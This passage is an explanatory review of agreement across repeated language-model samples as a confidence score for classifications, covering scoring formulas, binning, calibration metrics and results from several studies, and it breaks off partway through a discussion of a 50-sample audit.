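# Agreement across repeated samples as a confidence score for language-model classifications

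## How repeated answers become a confidence score and a bin

Large language models are now often used for routine classification. The prompt contains a text, such as a product review or a forum post, and a fixed list of labels, and the model replies with one of the labels. A single reply doesn't show how likely it is to be right, so one remedy is to ask the model the same question several times. If all ten replies out of ten are "spam", a user has some reason to rely on the label more than if the replies split six to four. The share of replies that give the most common label serves as a confidence score, which is commonly used to sort items into high, medium and low bins.

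Some people treat that share as a sign that the answer is correct, while others think it shows only that the model is stable, because a model can repeat a mistake as steadily as a right answer. A more cautious view accepts agreement as a confidence score once it has been compared with labelled examples and adjusted to match them. All three views use the same arithmetic, which involves more choices than one might expect.

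An item is one text or question, and a sample is one answer the model gives to it. K is the number of samples per item.

### Why the same prompt gives different labels

A model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token by a random draw. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the usual conversion, the softmax function:

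p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice. Suppose there are only two labels and their scores differ by 1. The higher-scoring label has probability 0.88 at T = 0.5, 0.73 at T = 1, and 0.62 at T = 2. So the same scores produce more or less agreement depending on the temperature, which people often choose without considering confidence. When the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the random draws also affect the reasoning, which can change the label.

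Repeated answers often differ even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, reports that commercial APIs are not deterministic at this setting. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate economics problems, each in four versions, five times at temperature 0. The final answer changed about 0.6 to 0.7 times per problem on average. Some of this variation may come from models on which the temperature setting has no effect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 such models in a catalogue of 205, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 on. For these models, the provider fixes how random the samples are.

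Repeated sampling became popular as a way to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and returned the most frequent final answer, a procedure now known as self-consistency voting. With Google's PaLM-540B model, the share of correct answers on a set of grade-school maths problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also noted, in a short passage on robustness, that the share of agreeing samples tracked accuracy and could serve as an uncertainty estimate, although Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, calls this use of agreement a downstream practice.

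### Three scores for one set of samples

The majority answer is the label that occurs most often among an item's K samples. The agreement score is its share of those samples. Many papers call this score "self-consistency" or "consistency", which readers can confuse with the voting procedure and sometimes with other measures. For example, Akimitsu reports a "consistency" based on how often the answer changes over five rounds. If one counts changes between consecutive rounds, the sequences A, A, A, B, B and A, B, A, B, A score 0.8 and 0.2 on that index, while both have an agreement score of 0.6.

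Two other scores also use the votes for answers other than the majority. The margin is the share of the majority answer minus the share of the runner-up. Normalized entropy measures how widely the votes spread over all the labels, from 0 (every vote on one label) to 1 (an even spread). Subtracting it from 1 gives a confidence score. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) describes all three scores and calls the margin "first-second distance".

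Take one item with three possible labels and ten samples that split 7, 2, 1:

- agreement score = 7/10 = 0.7
- margin = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5
- normalized entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) / ln 3 = 0.802 / 1.099 = 0.73, which gives a confidence of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27

The same ten answers yield 0.7, 0.5 or 0.27 depending on the score used, and the calculation doesn't make any of these the probability that the majority answer is right. With only two labels, the choice of score hardly matters because all three put items in the same order. The choice can matter when there are three or more labels. For example, a 7, 3, 0 split also has an agreement score of 0.7, but its margin is 0.4 instead of 0.5.

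Lyu and colleagues divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers that occurred, as do Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *Mirror-Consistency*. This can give an item less confidence than one whose votes are more spread out. The 7, 2, 1 split keeps its confidence of 0.27, because all three labels occur. For 7, 3, 0 the divisor becomes ln 2 and the confidence drops to 0.12, even though the votes are less spread out. Dividing by ln 3 gives 0.44 and restores the order. The formula also needs a special rule for items where all K samples give the same label, because it produces 0/0. It makes sense for open-ended questions, where the possible answers can't be counted in advance, but for a fixed set of labels, the logarithm of the number of labels is the better divisor.

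### Which scores can occur

The agreement score is the number of samples that gave the majority answer, divided by the total number of samples, K. That number is always at least K divided by the number of labels, rounded up, so the score can take only a few values.

| Samples per item | Labels | Possible agreement scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.67, 1.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |
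| 10 | 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.3, 0.4, and so on up to 1.0 |

A bin is a group of items whose scores fall in the same range. With five samples and two labels, the only possible scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. These become low, medium and high almost by default, without anyone deciding that 0.8 means medium confidence. With three samples and two labels, only two scores are possible, so a three-bin scheme always has an empty bin.

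The lowest possible score depends on the number of labels. Ding, who drew 50 samples per item on four-option science questions, notes a floor near 1/4 (the exact minimum is 13 votes in 50, or 0.26). When K is small, pure guessing scores above the floor on average because some label always comes out ahead by luck. Five coin flips give a score of 0.6 in 62.5% of cases, 0.8 in 31% and 1.0 in 6%, for an average of 0.69. A score of 0.6 is the lowest possible with five samples and two labels, but it is a strong majority with ten labels. Cut-points do not carry over between tasks unless the number of labels and K stay the same.

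Ties need a rule as well. Ten samples can split 5 to 5, and five samples over three labels can split 2, 2, 1, so an odd number of samples prevents ties only when there are two labels. The agreement score is the same whichever tied label is chosen, but the majority answer and the measured accuracy depend on the choice. Huang and colleagues pick one of the tied answers at random.

Some replies contain no recognizable label. Ding counts them as incorrect, but how to treat them in the agreement score is a separate decision. If ten samples contain seven "positive", one "negative" and two unreadable replies, the score is 0.7 with the unreadable replies in the denominator and 7/8, or 0.875, without them. In many schemes, those scores fall in different bins.

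### Where to cut

The simplest method is to fix a threshold in advance. Ding treats scores of 0.8 and above as high agreement. A fixed threshold is easy to state and reuse, but the size of the high-agreement bin then varies widely between models. On the science questions, half of the items reached 0.8 with gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and 77% did with the larger gpt-4.1. The wording of the rule also matters because there are so few possible scores. Every item with four votes out of five counts as high agreement under "at least 0.8" but not under "above 0.8".

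Bins can be kept the same size by ranking the items by score and cutting the list into equal groups, such as fifths. This works for continuous scores but mostly fails for agreement, because hundreds of items share the score 1.0 and there is no way to tell from the score which of them belong in the top fifth. Published bins may also be mislabeled. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports accuracy rising from 20% to 93% over five bins of a different, continuous score. It describes the bins as quantiles, meaning equal-sized groups, but the printed ranges are all 2.78 units wide, which suggests equal-width bins.

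A rule can also separate unanimous items from the rest. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, use a three-level version for figures that a model extracts from clinical-trial papers. High means that all T extraction attempts give the same value, medium means that at least half but not all of them match, and low means that fewer than half match. Unclear source text can also lower the grade. Medium and low values go to a human reviewer, and together they typically make up no more than 10% of the data. The three levels suit numbers because every attempt can produce a different value. On a yes-or-no task, at least half of the attempts always agree, so disagreement alone could never put an item in the low bin. It is also unclear what agreement means in this system, because the attempts are not independent samples.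 They come from a loop in which the model rereads the document to correct its earlier values.

Unanimity also becomes less likely as K grows. A model that gives its most frequent label for each item 90% of the time is unanimous on 73% of items with three samples per item and on 12% with twenty.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model classifies each of 1,000 items five times, choosing between two labels each time. Every item also has a reference label. Support is the number of labelled items in a bin, and bin accuracy is the share of those items whose majority answer matches the reference label.

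| Bin | Agreement score | Support | Correct | Bin accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 850 | 765 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0.10 |
| Low | 0.6 | 50 | 29 | 58% | 0.02 |

Overall accuracy is (765 + 70 + 29) / 1,000, or 86.4%. As hoped, accuracy is highest in the high bin and lowest in the low bin, although the low bin's figure is uncertain because it rests on only 50 items. The high bin contains 85 of the 136 wrong answers because it contains most of the items. A flawless human reviewer who checked all 150 medium and low items would find 51 errors and leave the other 85 in place.

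Coverage is the share of items a user accepts when keeping only those above a confidence threshold. Accepting only the high bin gives 85% coverage at 90% accuracy. Adding the medium bin gives 95% coverage at 87.9% accuracy, and accepting everything gives 100% coverage at 86.4% accuracy. These are the only three options, so a user who wants 95% accuracy can't get it by raising the threshold, even if they are willing to discard half the items.

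This coarseness can distort published comparisons. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) took four samples per item, which allows at most four scores. They summarized each confidence method by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of items rejected. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every item is rejected. Straight lines between the few real points therefore add accuracy at thresholds that do not exist. In the invented example, such a line would climb from 90% to 100% across the whole unanimous bin. In the paper, agreement scored 0.808 and ranked first of five methods with straight lines, but scored 0.683 and ranked last with steps, which hold the curve level until the next real threshold.

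Calibration is the match between a confidence score and the accuracy observed at that score. Its usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by support:

ECE = Σ (support of bin / all items) × |bin accuracy − average score in bin|

In the example, the ECE is 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.096. The scores are too high in every bin, so the ECE equals the difference between the average score, 0.96, and the overall accuracy, 0.864. When some scores are too high and others too low, the gaps can cancel within a wide bin, and the ECE then changes with the number of bins. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each item's confidence and its outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

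### Ranking items and giving probabilities

Researchers use AUROC to measure how well a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example there are 864 × 136 = 117,504 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 40,485 of them. Another 67,734, more than half of all pairs, are ties, mostly between two unanimous items, and no choice of cut-points can break them. Counting the ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.63.

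Replacing the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 with the observed accuracies 0.90, 0.70 and 0.58 lowers the ECE on these 1,000 items from 0.096 to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.63 because the order of the items has not changed, so a score can rank items well even if its values should not be read as percentages. Giving every item the same confidence, 0.864, also brings the ECE to zero, but the AUROC falls to 0.5. A score with a low ECE can therefore be useless for deciding which items to review.

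Real data show the same split. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several signals on 842 test questions, about 28% of which the models answered correctly. After calibration, the confidence that the models stated in words had a low ECE because it stayed close to that overall rate, but it separated right from wrong answers poorly. Agreement over ten samples had about twice the resolution, which measures how far the accuracies of the bins spread around the overall accuracy. Agreement was less well calibrated, plausibly because ten samples give a coarse score.

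A ranking is enough for choosing the 200 most doubtful items for review, but someone who has to promise a client that accepted labels are 95% accurate needs probabilities, or at least reliable accuracy estimates for each bin.

### Accuracy of the vote and accuracy of one sample

When each item has several samples, "accuracy" can mean two things, and studies often confuse them. Ding distinguishes sample accuracy, the share of an item's K samples that are correct, from majority correctness, which is 1 if the majority answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For the 7, 2, 1 item, if the reference label is the answer with seven votes, sample accuracy is 0.7 and majority correctness is 1. If it is the answer with two votes, sample accuracy is 0.2 and majority correctness is 0.

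When there are two possible answers, majority voting raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions the model usually gets wrong. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, calculate that in this case a model that is right 60% of the time on a question needs 40 votes to reach 90% accuracy. With five votes it reaches 68%. If the model is right 40% of the time, five votes lower its accuracy to 32%.

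In the invented example, majority-vote accuracy and average single-sample accuracy are equal for unanimous items, but single-sample accuracy is lower in the other bins. Each medium item has four votes for one label and one for the other. The majority label is correct for 70% of these items, so average single-sample accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. In the low bin, single-sample accuracy is 52% and majority-vote accuracy is 58%. Over all items, they are 85.3% and 86.4%. A study that sorts items by agreement but reports single-sample accuracy will therefore show a steeper drop from the high bin to the low bin than majority-vote accuracy would.

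Confusing sample accuracy with majority correctness also affects correlations. When the majority answer is right, an item's sample accuracy equals its agreement score. When it is wrong, sample accuracy is at most 1 minus the agreement score, so it tends to fall as agreement rises. Correlating agreement with sample accuracy mixes these opposite patterns, which may be why Ding found almost no correlation (0.12, with an interval that included zero) for gpt-4.1-nano on the science questions, where most majority answers were wrong. The correlation between agreement and majority correctness was clearer (0.21). Majority correctness is the right measure for a system that returns the majority answer.

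## The case that agreement signals correctness

The argument that agreement signals correctness is that a model's samples are unlikely to match when it has little to go on. When a text clearly fits one label, the model gives that label nearly all the probability and repeats it across samples, whereas a text that fits several labels about equally well spreads the probability and produces different answers. A model guessing at random among four labels would give the same answer five times in a row only once in 256 attempts. Guessing is therefore a poor explanation for five matching samples, and it is more natural to conclude that something in the text points to that label.

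A further argument applies to models that reason before they answer. Wang and colleagues based self-consistency voting on the hypothesis that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. A maths problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two different mistakes are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. The argument is weaker when there are fewer possible answers, and with only two labels every mistake produces the same wrong label.

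Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain of reasoning by the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to it. With PaLM-540B, this gave 74.1% accuracy on the grade-school maths problems, against 74.4% for a plain vote count. The weights made little difference because the adjusted probabilities were similar for right and wrong solutions, so the useful information came from how often each answer appeared.

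The agreement score also requires little from the user. Companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that returns text and may hide the underlying probabilities. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (2024) describes two families of confidence methods for such models, which either compare several answers or ask the model to assess its own answer. Neither needs access to the model's parameters. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) adds that agreement needs no labelled examples or extra training. When the set of options is fixed, it also doesn't need a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. A team with ten thousand unlabelled forum posts can rank them by agreement before reading any of them.

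Some researchers trust the score enough to train on it. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes teaching a model to state its confidence, using the agreement score over ten samples as the target. Because that target doesn't use reference answers, the method relies on agreement tracking correctness.

### Samples as independent raters

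The mathematical version of the argument comes from work with human labellers. Researchers who hire students or crowd workers often give the same text to several of them, assuming that a label they all choose independently is more reliable than one person's label. *Decoding Unstructured Text* (Boehnke, Pontikes and Bhargava, 2024) traces the idea to the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century work on group decisions and gives a formula for the case where all the raters must agree.

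Suppose a question has two possible answers, and m raters answer it independently, each with probability p of being right. All of them are right with probability p^m. All of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^m, and since there is only one wrong answer, they then agree on it. In every other case they disagree. Given that they agree, the probability that their answer is right is therefore

p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

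If five raters (m = 5) independently answer a two-option question, each with probability p = 0.8 of being correct, all five are right with probability p^m = 0.32768 and all five are wrong with probability (1 − p)^m = 0.00032. A unanimous answer is therefore correct with probability 0.32768 / (0.32768 + 0.00032), or about 0.999. That is an error rate of about one in a thousand, compared with one in five for a single rater.

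The same reasoning covers split votes. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p / (1 − p), which is 4 here, so opposing votes cancel. A four-to-one split leaves three net votes, so the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1.

| Split of five votes | Share of items | Odds that the majority answer is right | Bin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
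| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 4 to 1 | 80.0% |

If samples behaved like these raters, sorting classifications into bins of high, medium and low agreement would need no further justification. Even the medium bin would contain few errors, and labels in the low bin would be as accurate as a single rater's.

The argument is stronger when a question has more options, provided that errors are spread across them. Suppose a question has four options and five independent raters are each right only 40% of the time, with their errors split evenly among the three wrong options. All five give the right answer with probability 0.4^5 = 0.01024, and all five give the same wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.2^5 = 0.00096. A unanimous answer is therefore right 91% of the time, even though each rater is usually wrong. On a two-option question, unanimous answers from raters with the same accuracy would be right only 12%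 of the time, because all their errors fall on one label.

The formula assumes that every item has the same p, so a language model with 80% accuracy must have an 80% chance of classifying each text correctly. If p differs between items, the unanimous answers include some from texts on which the model is reliably wrong. The formula also assumes independence. Repeated samples are independent in a narrow sense, because the model draws each answer without seeing the others. However, they come from the same model and prompt, so they share any tendency to misclassify a particular text.

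Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, tried to make the votes more diverse. They gave each model 31 roles, among them a literary critic, a taxi driver and a pirate, and asked which of two stories was more similar to a third. With the open model Qwen3 14B, the individual roles scored between 67% and 72% on 200 development items, and a majority vote of all 31 scored 74.3%. A majority vote of 31 independent raters, each with a 0.69 probability of being right on every item, would score about 99%. Errors were less correlated among the roles with an explicit analytical method than among the everyday characters (an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of roles, against 0.46), but both figures are far above zero, the value that independence requires. Repeated samples from a single prompt have even fewer sources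 of variation.

### What repetition added on press-release headlines

Boehnke and colleagues tested whether repeated runs of a model improve classification as extra human labellers do. The task was to decide whether a press-release headline is about a corporate acquisition or merger. Two of the authors labelled 1,155 headlines and kept the 1,022 on which they agreed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then classified each headline up to 25 times at temperature 1, with either short or detailed instructions, and stated a confidence between 0% and 100% each time. A headline counted as resolved only if every run gave the same classification and the average stated confidence reached a threshold. The paper uses "accuracy" to mean the correlation between the model's labels and the two authors' labels on the resolved headlines, so its accuracy figures are not percentages of correct answers.

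Adding runs did not measurably improve the correlation when Boehnke and colleagues left out the strictest threshold. Each additional run changed it by 0.00007, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each one also left about 3.4 more headlines unresolved.

Repetition did help when the average stated confidence had to be 100%. Each additional run raised the correlation by 0.006, or about 0.15 over 25 runs, but left about 14 more headlines unresolved. This is probably because stating full confidence 25 times is a stricter requirement than stating it once. The 100% threshold itself also had a large effect, giving a correlation 0.19 higher than no threshold when averaged over all numbers of runs. Boehnke and colleagues report the same pattern for three other wordings of the prompt.

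An appendix tests the agreement score by itself, without the stated confidence. Keeping only the unanimous headlines raised the correlation by 0.017 compared with keeping nearly all headlines, and by 0.004 compared with keeping those that scored at least 0.85. The correlation rose more with human labellers. Thirteen trained students labelled the same headlines, and the correlation with the experts rose from around 0.5 or 0.6 with two or three students per headline to above 0.7 with five or six. The human comparison is rough because the number of students varied by headline, and only 49 headlines had six or more.

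The formula can be checked against these data. GPT-4 with detailed instructions gave the same classification in all 25 runs for 88% of headlines. If every headline had the same p, p would have to be about 0.995, since 0.995^25 is about 0.88. A classifier with that p would match the experts almost perfectly, but GPT-4's correlation with them is about 0.6 in the appendix regression, so a single p cannot produce both figures.

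This is strong evidence against treating model runs as extra raters, but weaker evidence against using agreement as a confidence signal. Boehnke and colleagues excluded the 133 headlines on which two experts disagreed, and the samples would probably have varied most on those. An agreement filter would also have removed few of the remaining headlines. Across the four combinations of model and instructions, between 76% and 97% of headlines received the same label in all 25 runs, and very few had an agreement score below 0.85. Removing so few headlines can't change the average for the rest by much, however poor the results on the removed ones are.

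### The gap between unanimous and split items

Testing whether agreement signals correctness requires comparing the items a filter keeps with the items it removes. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) made this comparison in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, which became the main early study of agreement in text classification. They used GPT-4 to repeat 27 annotation tasks from recent social-science articles, each as a yes-or-no question. One task was to decide whether Cold War deliberations concerned political or military matters, and another was to find tweets that criticize the findings of a scientific paper. The labels came from password-protected archives or directly from the original researchers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen them in training. If it had memorized the labels, its answers would be unanimous and correct for reasons that don't apply to new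 texts.

GPT-4 labelled each text at least seven times at temperature 0.6. All the samples agreed on 85.1% of the texts, and accuracy on those texts was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the others. GPT-4 also correctly labelled a larger share of both the true "yes" cases (by 16.4 points) and the true "no" cases (by 21.4 points) when the samples were unanimous.

Pangakis and colleagues report the gap without the two accuracies behind it, but their other figures allow an estimate. Mean accuracy over the 27 tasks was 0.855. If x is the accuracy on unanimous texts, then

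0.851x + 0.149(x − 0.194) = 0.855

which gives x = 0.884. Accuracy was thus about 88% on unanimous texts and 69% on the rest. Out of 1,000 texts, 851 would be unanimous and contain about 99 errors, while the other 149 would contain about 46. Roughly two thirds of all errors would sit in the unanimous group, where the score gives no warning. The estimate mixes an average over tasks with a share of all labelled items, and the tasks differ in size, so the true figures could be several points away.

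With these numbers, a split text is about 2.7 times as likely to be wrong as a unanimous one, so it makes sense to have a human review the split texts. Yet dropping every split text would raise accuracy only from 85.5% to 88.4%. Pangakis and colleagues recommend the score for finding difficult cases, while Boehnke and colleagues advise against paying for repeated runs without a confidence threshold. These recommendations are compatible because, when most texts are unanimous, split texts can have a clearly higher error rate even though removing them improves accuracy only slightly.

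Part of the gap may also come from differences between tasks. Imagine two tasks of equal size. GPT-4 is right on 95% of texts and unanimous on 95% in the easy task, and both figures are 70% in the hard one. Suppose also that within each task, GPT-4 is equally accurate on unanimous and split texts, so agreement doesn't help predict which answers are correct. When the two tasks are combined, accuracy is still 84% for unanimous texts and 74% for split ones, because most unanimous texts come from the easy task and most split texts come from the hard one. Pangakis and colleagues say that the 19.4-point gap holds "across tasks", which could mean either an average of 27 separate gaps or one gap in the combined data. Someone running a single task needs to know the gap within that task, which could be smaller.

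In a follow-up paper, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) give the same three differences and again put the unanimous share at roughly 85%. But they describe taking at least five samples at temperature 0.7, while the earlier paper describes at least seven at 0.6. Both settings affect how often a model is unanimous, so it is unclear which conditions the 85% describes. Pangakis and Wolken also explain that disagreement is hard to interpret. Samples may differ because the model performs poorly, because the text is ambiguous, or because the temperature adds arbitrary randomness, and the score doesn't show which. They therefore use it only to gauge confidence in individual annotations, not to judge the annotations' overall quality.

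### Questions with more than two options

Arana and colleagues found a much wider gap than the one for GPT-4's annotations. They ran 130 prompts through four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), sampling each of the 520 prompt-model pairs five times at temperature 0.7. The majority answer was wrong in 40 of the 421 unanimous cases (9.5%) and in 61 of the 99 split cases (61.6%). With vote entropy as the score, they report AUROCs from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain (interval 0.51 to 0.77) because that model made only about 14 errors.

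The results differ sharply by type of task. The AUROC was 0.963 for 30 instructions with a formal constraint (such as listing three colours in a particular data format), 0.680 for 50 grade-school maths problems and 0.656 for 50 multiple-choice knowledge questions.

The 0.963 is misleading as evidence about agreement. For the constraint prompts, Arana and colleagues used a program to check whether each reply met the constraint, then measured agreement among the pass/fail results rather than among the replies themselves. They used the same results to judge correctness, so five passes are by definition a unanimous and correct answer. Anyone who has such a program can run it on a single reply and doesn't need a confidence score.

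The constraint prompts also account for about 30 of the 101 errors, and these errors cluster at high entropy, which widens the overall gap between unanimous and split cases. For classification with fixed labels, the relevant result is the AUROC of 0.656 on multiple choice, based on 200 cases with about 59 errors. This is better than chance but far below what the independent-rater formula predicts.

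Arana and colleagues also used the score to decide which prompts to retry. When the votes were too spread out, they asked the model again and told it to reason step by step. Accuracy over all tasks rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. Part of that gain comes from the step-by-step instruction, which the first attempt lacked, but retrying an equal number of randomly chosen prompts the same way brought only a modest gain. This suggests that the score helped identify prompts where a retry was worthwhile.

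The data that come closest to showing wrong answers scattering across options are from medicine. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, analysed 7,200 four-option questions with five samples each. The five answers included an average of 2.25 different options when the majority answer was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. For three quarters of the wrong majority answers, the samples covered three or all four options. All five samples agreed for 15.3% of the right majority answers and only 0.7% of the wrong ones.

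So a right answer was about 22 times as likely to be unanimous as a wrong one. If half of the majority answers were right, a guess consistent with the accuracies in the paper, unanimous answers would be about 96% accurate but would make up only 8% of the questions. The published shares imply an AUROC of about 0.73 for the number of different options chosen, somewhat higher than Arana and colleagues found for multiple choice. This count differs slightly from the agreement score because it treats a 4 to 1 split and a 3 to 2 split alike.

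85% of the right answers were not unanimous, whereas GPT-4 was unanimous on 85% of all texts in the annotation tasks. The difference comes mostly from the models. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula used small open models from Google, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. On the largest set of questions, without reference material, their accuracy by majority vote ranged from 77% for the strongest model down to 27% for the weakest, barely above guessing. Every sample also contained a new chain of reasoning, generated at temperature 0.7, that could lead to any of three wrong options.

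Simple arithmetic gives similar unanimity rates. A model that gives the right answer in 65% of samples gives it five times in a row only 12% of the time. To be unanimous over seven samples on 85% of texts, a model has to repeat its usual label about 98% of the time. Unanimous answers were thus rare for the small medical models and usual for GPT-4, so "high agreement" selected very different shares of the items in the two studies.

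Pooling affects the medical figures as well, because they combine five models of very different strength. The weakest model would seldom be unanimous or right, and the strongest would more often be both, so part of the difference in agreement between right and wrong answers reflects which model was answering. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest that clinical systems could flag low-agreement answers for human review. In their data, flagging every question on which the five samples gave three or more different options would catch 75% of the wrong answers, but also 36% of the right ones.

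## The case that agreement shows stability, not correctness

Critics argue that the agreement score measures how likely a model is to repeat itself, not whether its label is correct. For any item, the model, prompt and temperature together fix a probability for each label, and the agreement score approaches the largest of those probabilities as the number of samples grows. More samples only make the score a more precise estimate of that probability. If a model labels a post "not spam" 90% of the time, a large number of samples will give a score near 0.9 whether or not the post is spam. For the same reason, majority voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong, a problem that Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, calls backfire.

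A model may favour one label because it knows the answer, because it has learned a common misconception, or because it tends to choose the first option. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) studies models that judge which of two replies is better. It describes the extreme case of a judge that always picks the reply in position A, and so agrees with itself perfectly while ignoring what the replies say. Of the 16 models that took both of the paper's tests, two partly fit this pattern. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means perfect repetition. But when every pair appeared in both orders, the share of verdicts for position A was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge for Qwen, and 12.5 points away for Gemini.

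The argument comes from measurement theory, which separates reliability (getting the same result again) from validity (measuring the intended thing). A kitchen scale that always adds 50 grams is reliable but wrong. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) applies the distinction to a model that scored public consultation submissions in five separate passes. Scores from different passes correlated at 0.994 to 0.996, but this agreement could not show whether they measured the intended concepts.

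*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines its repeated-sampling confidence as a measure of stability, "not a calibrated probability of correctness". The researchers gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Without reference material, average confidence was 0.95 on right answers and 0.88 on wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. These averages don't show how well the score separates the two groups, but about two thirds of the potentially harmful errors had a confidence of at least 0.80, so a filter that accepted answers at that level would have let them through.

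### When nearly every item is unanimous

In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models classify 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative for a company's share price. Each model labelled each article five times at temperature 0. According to the abstract, all five labels matched on 90% to 98% of articles. The detailed results give 88% to 98% for most models, but 76% and 86% for the two DeepSeek models. Accuracy against a news service's labels ranged from 76% to 88%.

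As with the press-release headlines, removing so few split items can't change accuracy by much, and the exact limits are easy to calculate. Let u be the share of items that are unanimous, A the overall accuracy, a the accuracy on unanimous items and s the accuracy on split items. Then

A = u × a + (1 − u) × s, so a = (A − (1 − u) × s) / u

The value of s must lie between 0 and 1. If 95% of items are unanimous and overall accuracy is 80%, there are two extremes:

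- every split item is right, and a = (0.80 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.79
- every split item is wrong, and a = 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84

Accuracy in the unanimous bin must therefore lie between about 79% and 84%, whatever the model or task. Knowing that an item's samples all agree raises its expected accuracy by at most four points.

Google's gemma3:27B comes even closer to this situation. It was unanimous on 98.4% of the articles and 82% accurate overall, so its accuracy on the unanimous articles was between 82% and 83%. It made about 243 errors per run. Only about 22 articles were split, so at least 221 of those errors were on articles with an agreement score of 1.

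The bound doesn't limit accuracy on the split items, so a low agreement score may still be a useful warning. The bound also loosens quickly as fewer items are unanimous. The smallest DeepSeek model was unanimous on 76% of articles and 78% accurate overall, so its accuracy on the unanimous articles could be anywhere from 71% to 100%.

Part of the unanimity comes from the temperature setting. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. At a higher temperature, some of the 1,350 articles would probably have lost their unanimous verdicts, and those articles might have included a larger share of the errors.

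The reference labels are also imperfect. The news service assigns them by looking for keywords in an article's title and subtitle, which may be why the tiny gemma3:1B had the highest accuracy of all 14 models. Megahed and colleagues also scored the same answers against the share price's movement on the next trading day, relative to the S&P 500. Accuracy then fell to between 48% and 53%, about chance. The agreement scores did not change, because they depend only on the models' answers and not on what counts as correct.

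### Fifty samples per question

The largest direct test of the score is Ding's audit from July 2026, which used data from 53 graduate students completing a course assignment. Each student compared two conditions on the same questions, either two sizes of model or one model with and without an instruction to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). All the models belonged to OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, and the temperature was 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Students drew 50 samples per question in each condition, for a total of 265,000 samples across 5,300 combinations of student, question and condition.

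Ding measured the rank correlation between the agreement score and whether the majority answer was correct. This correlation is 0 when the two are unrelated and rises as higher scores more often accompany correct answers. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. The six GPQA values, which are the most relevant to tasks with fixed options, ranged from 0.20 to 0.38.

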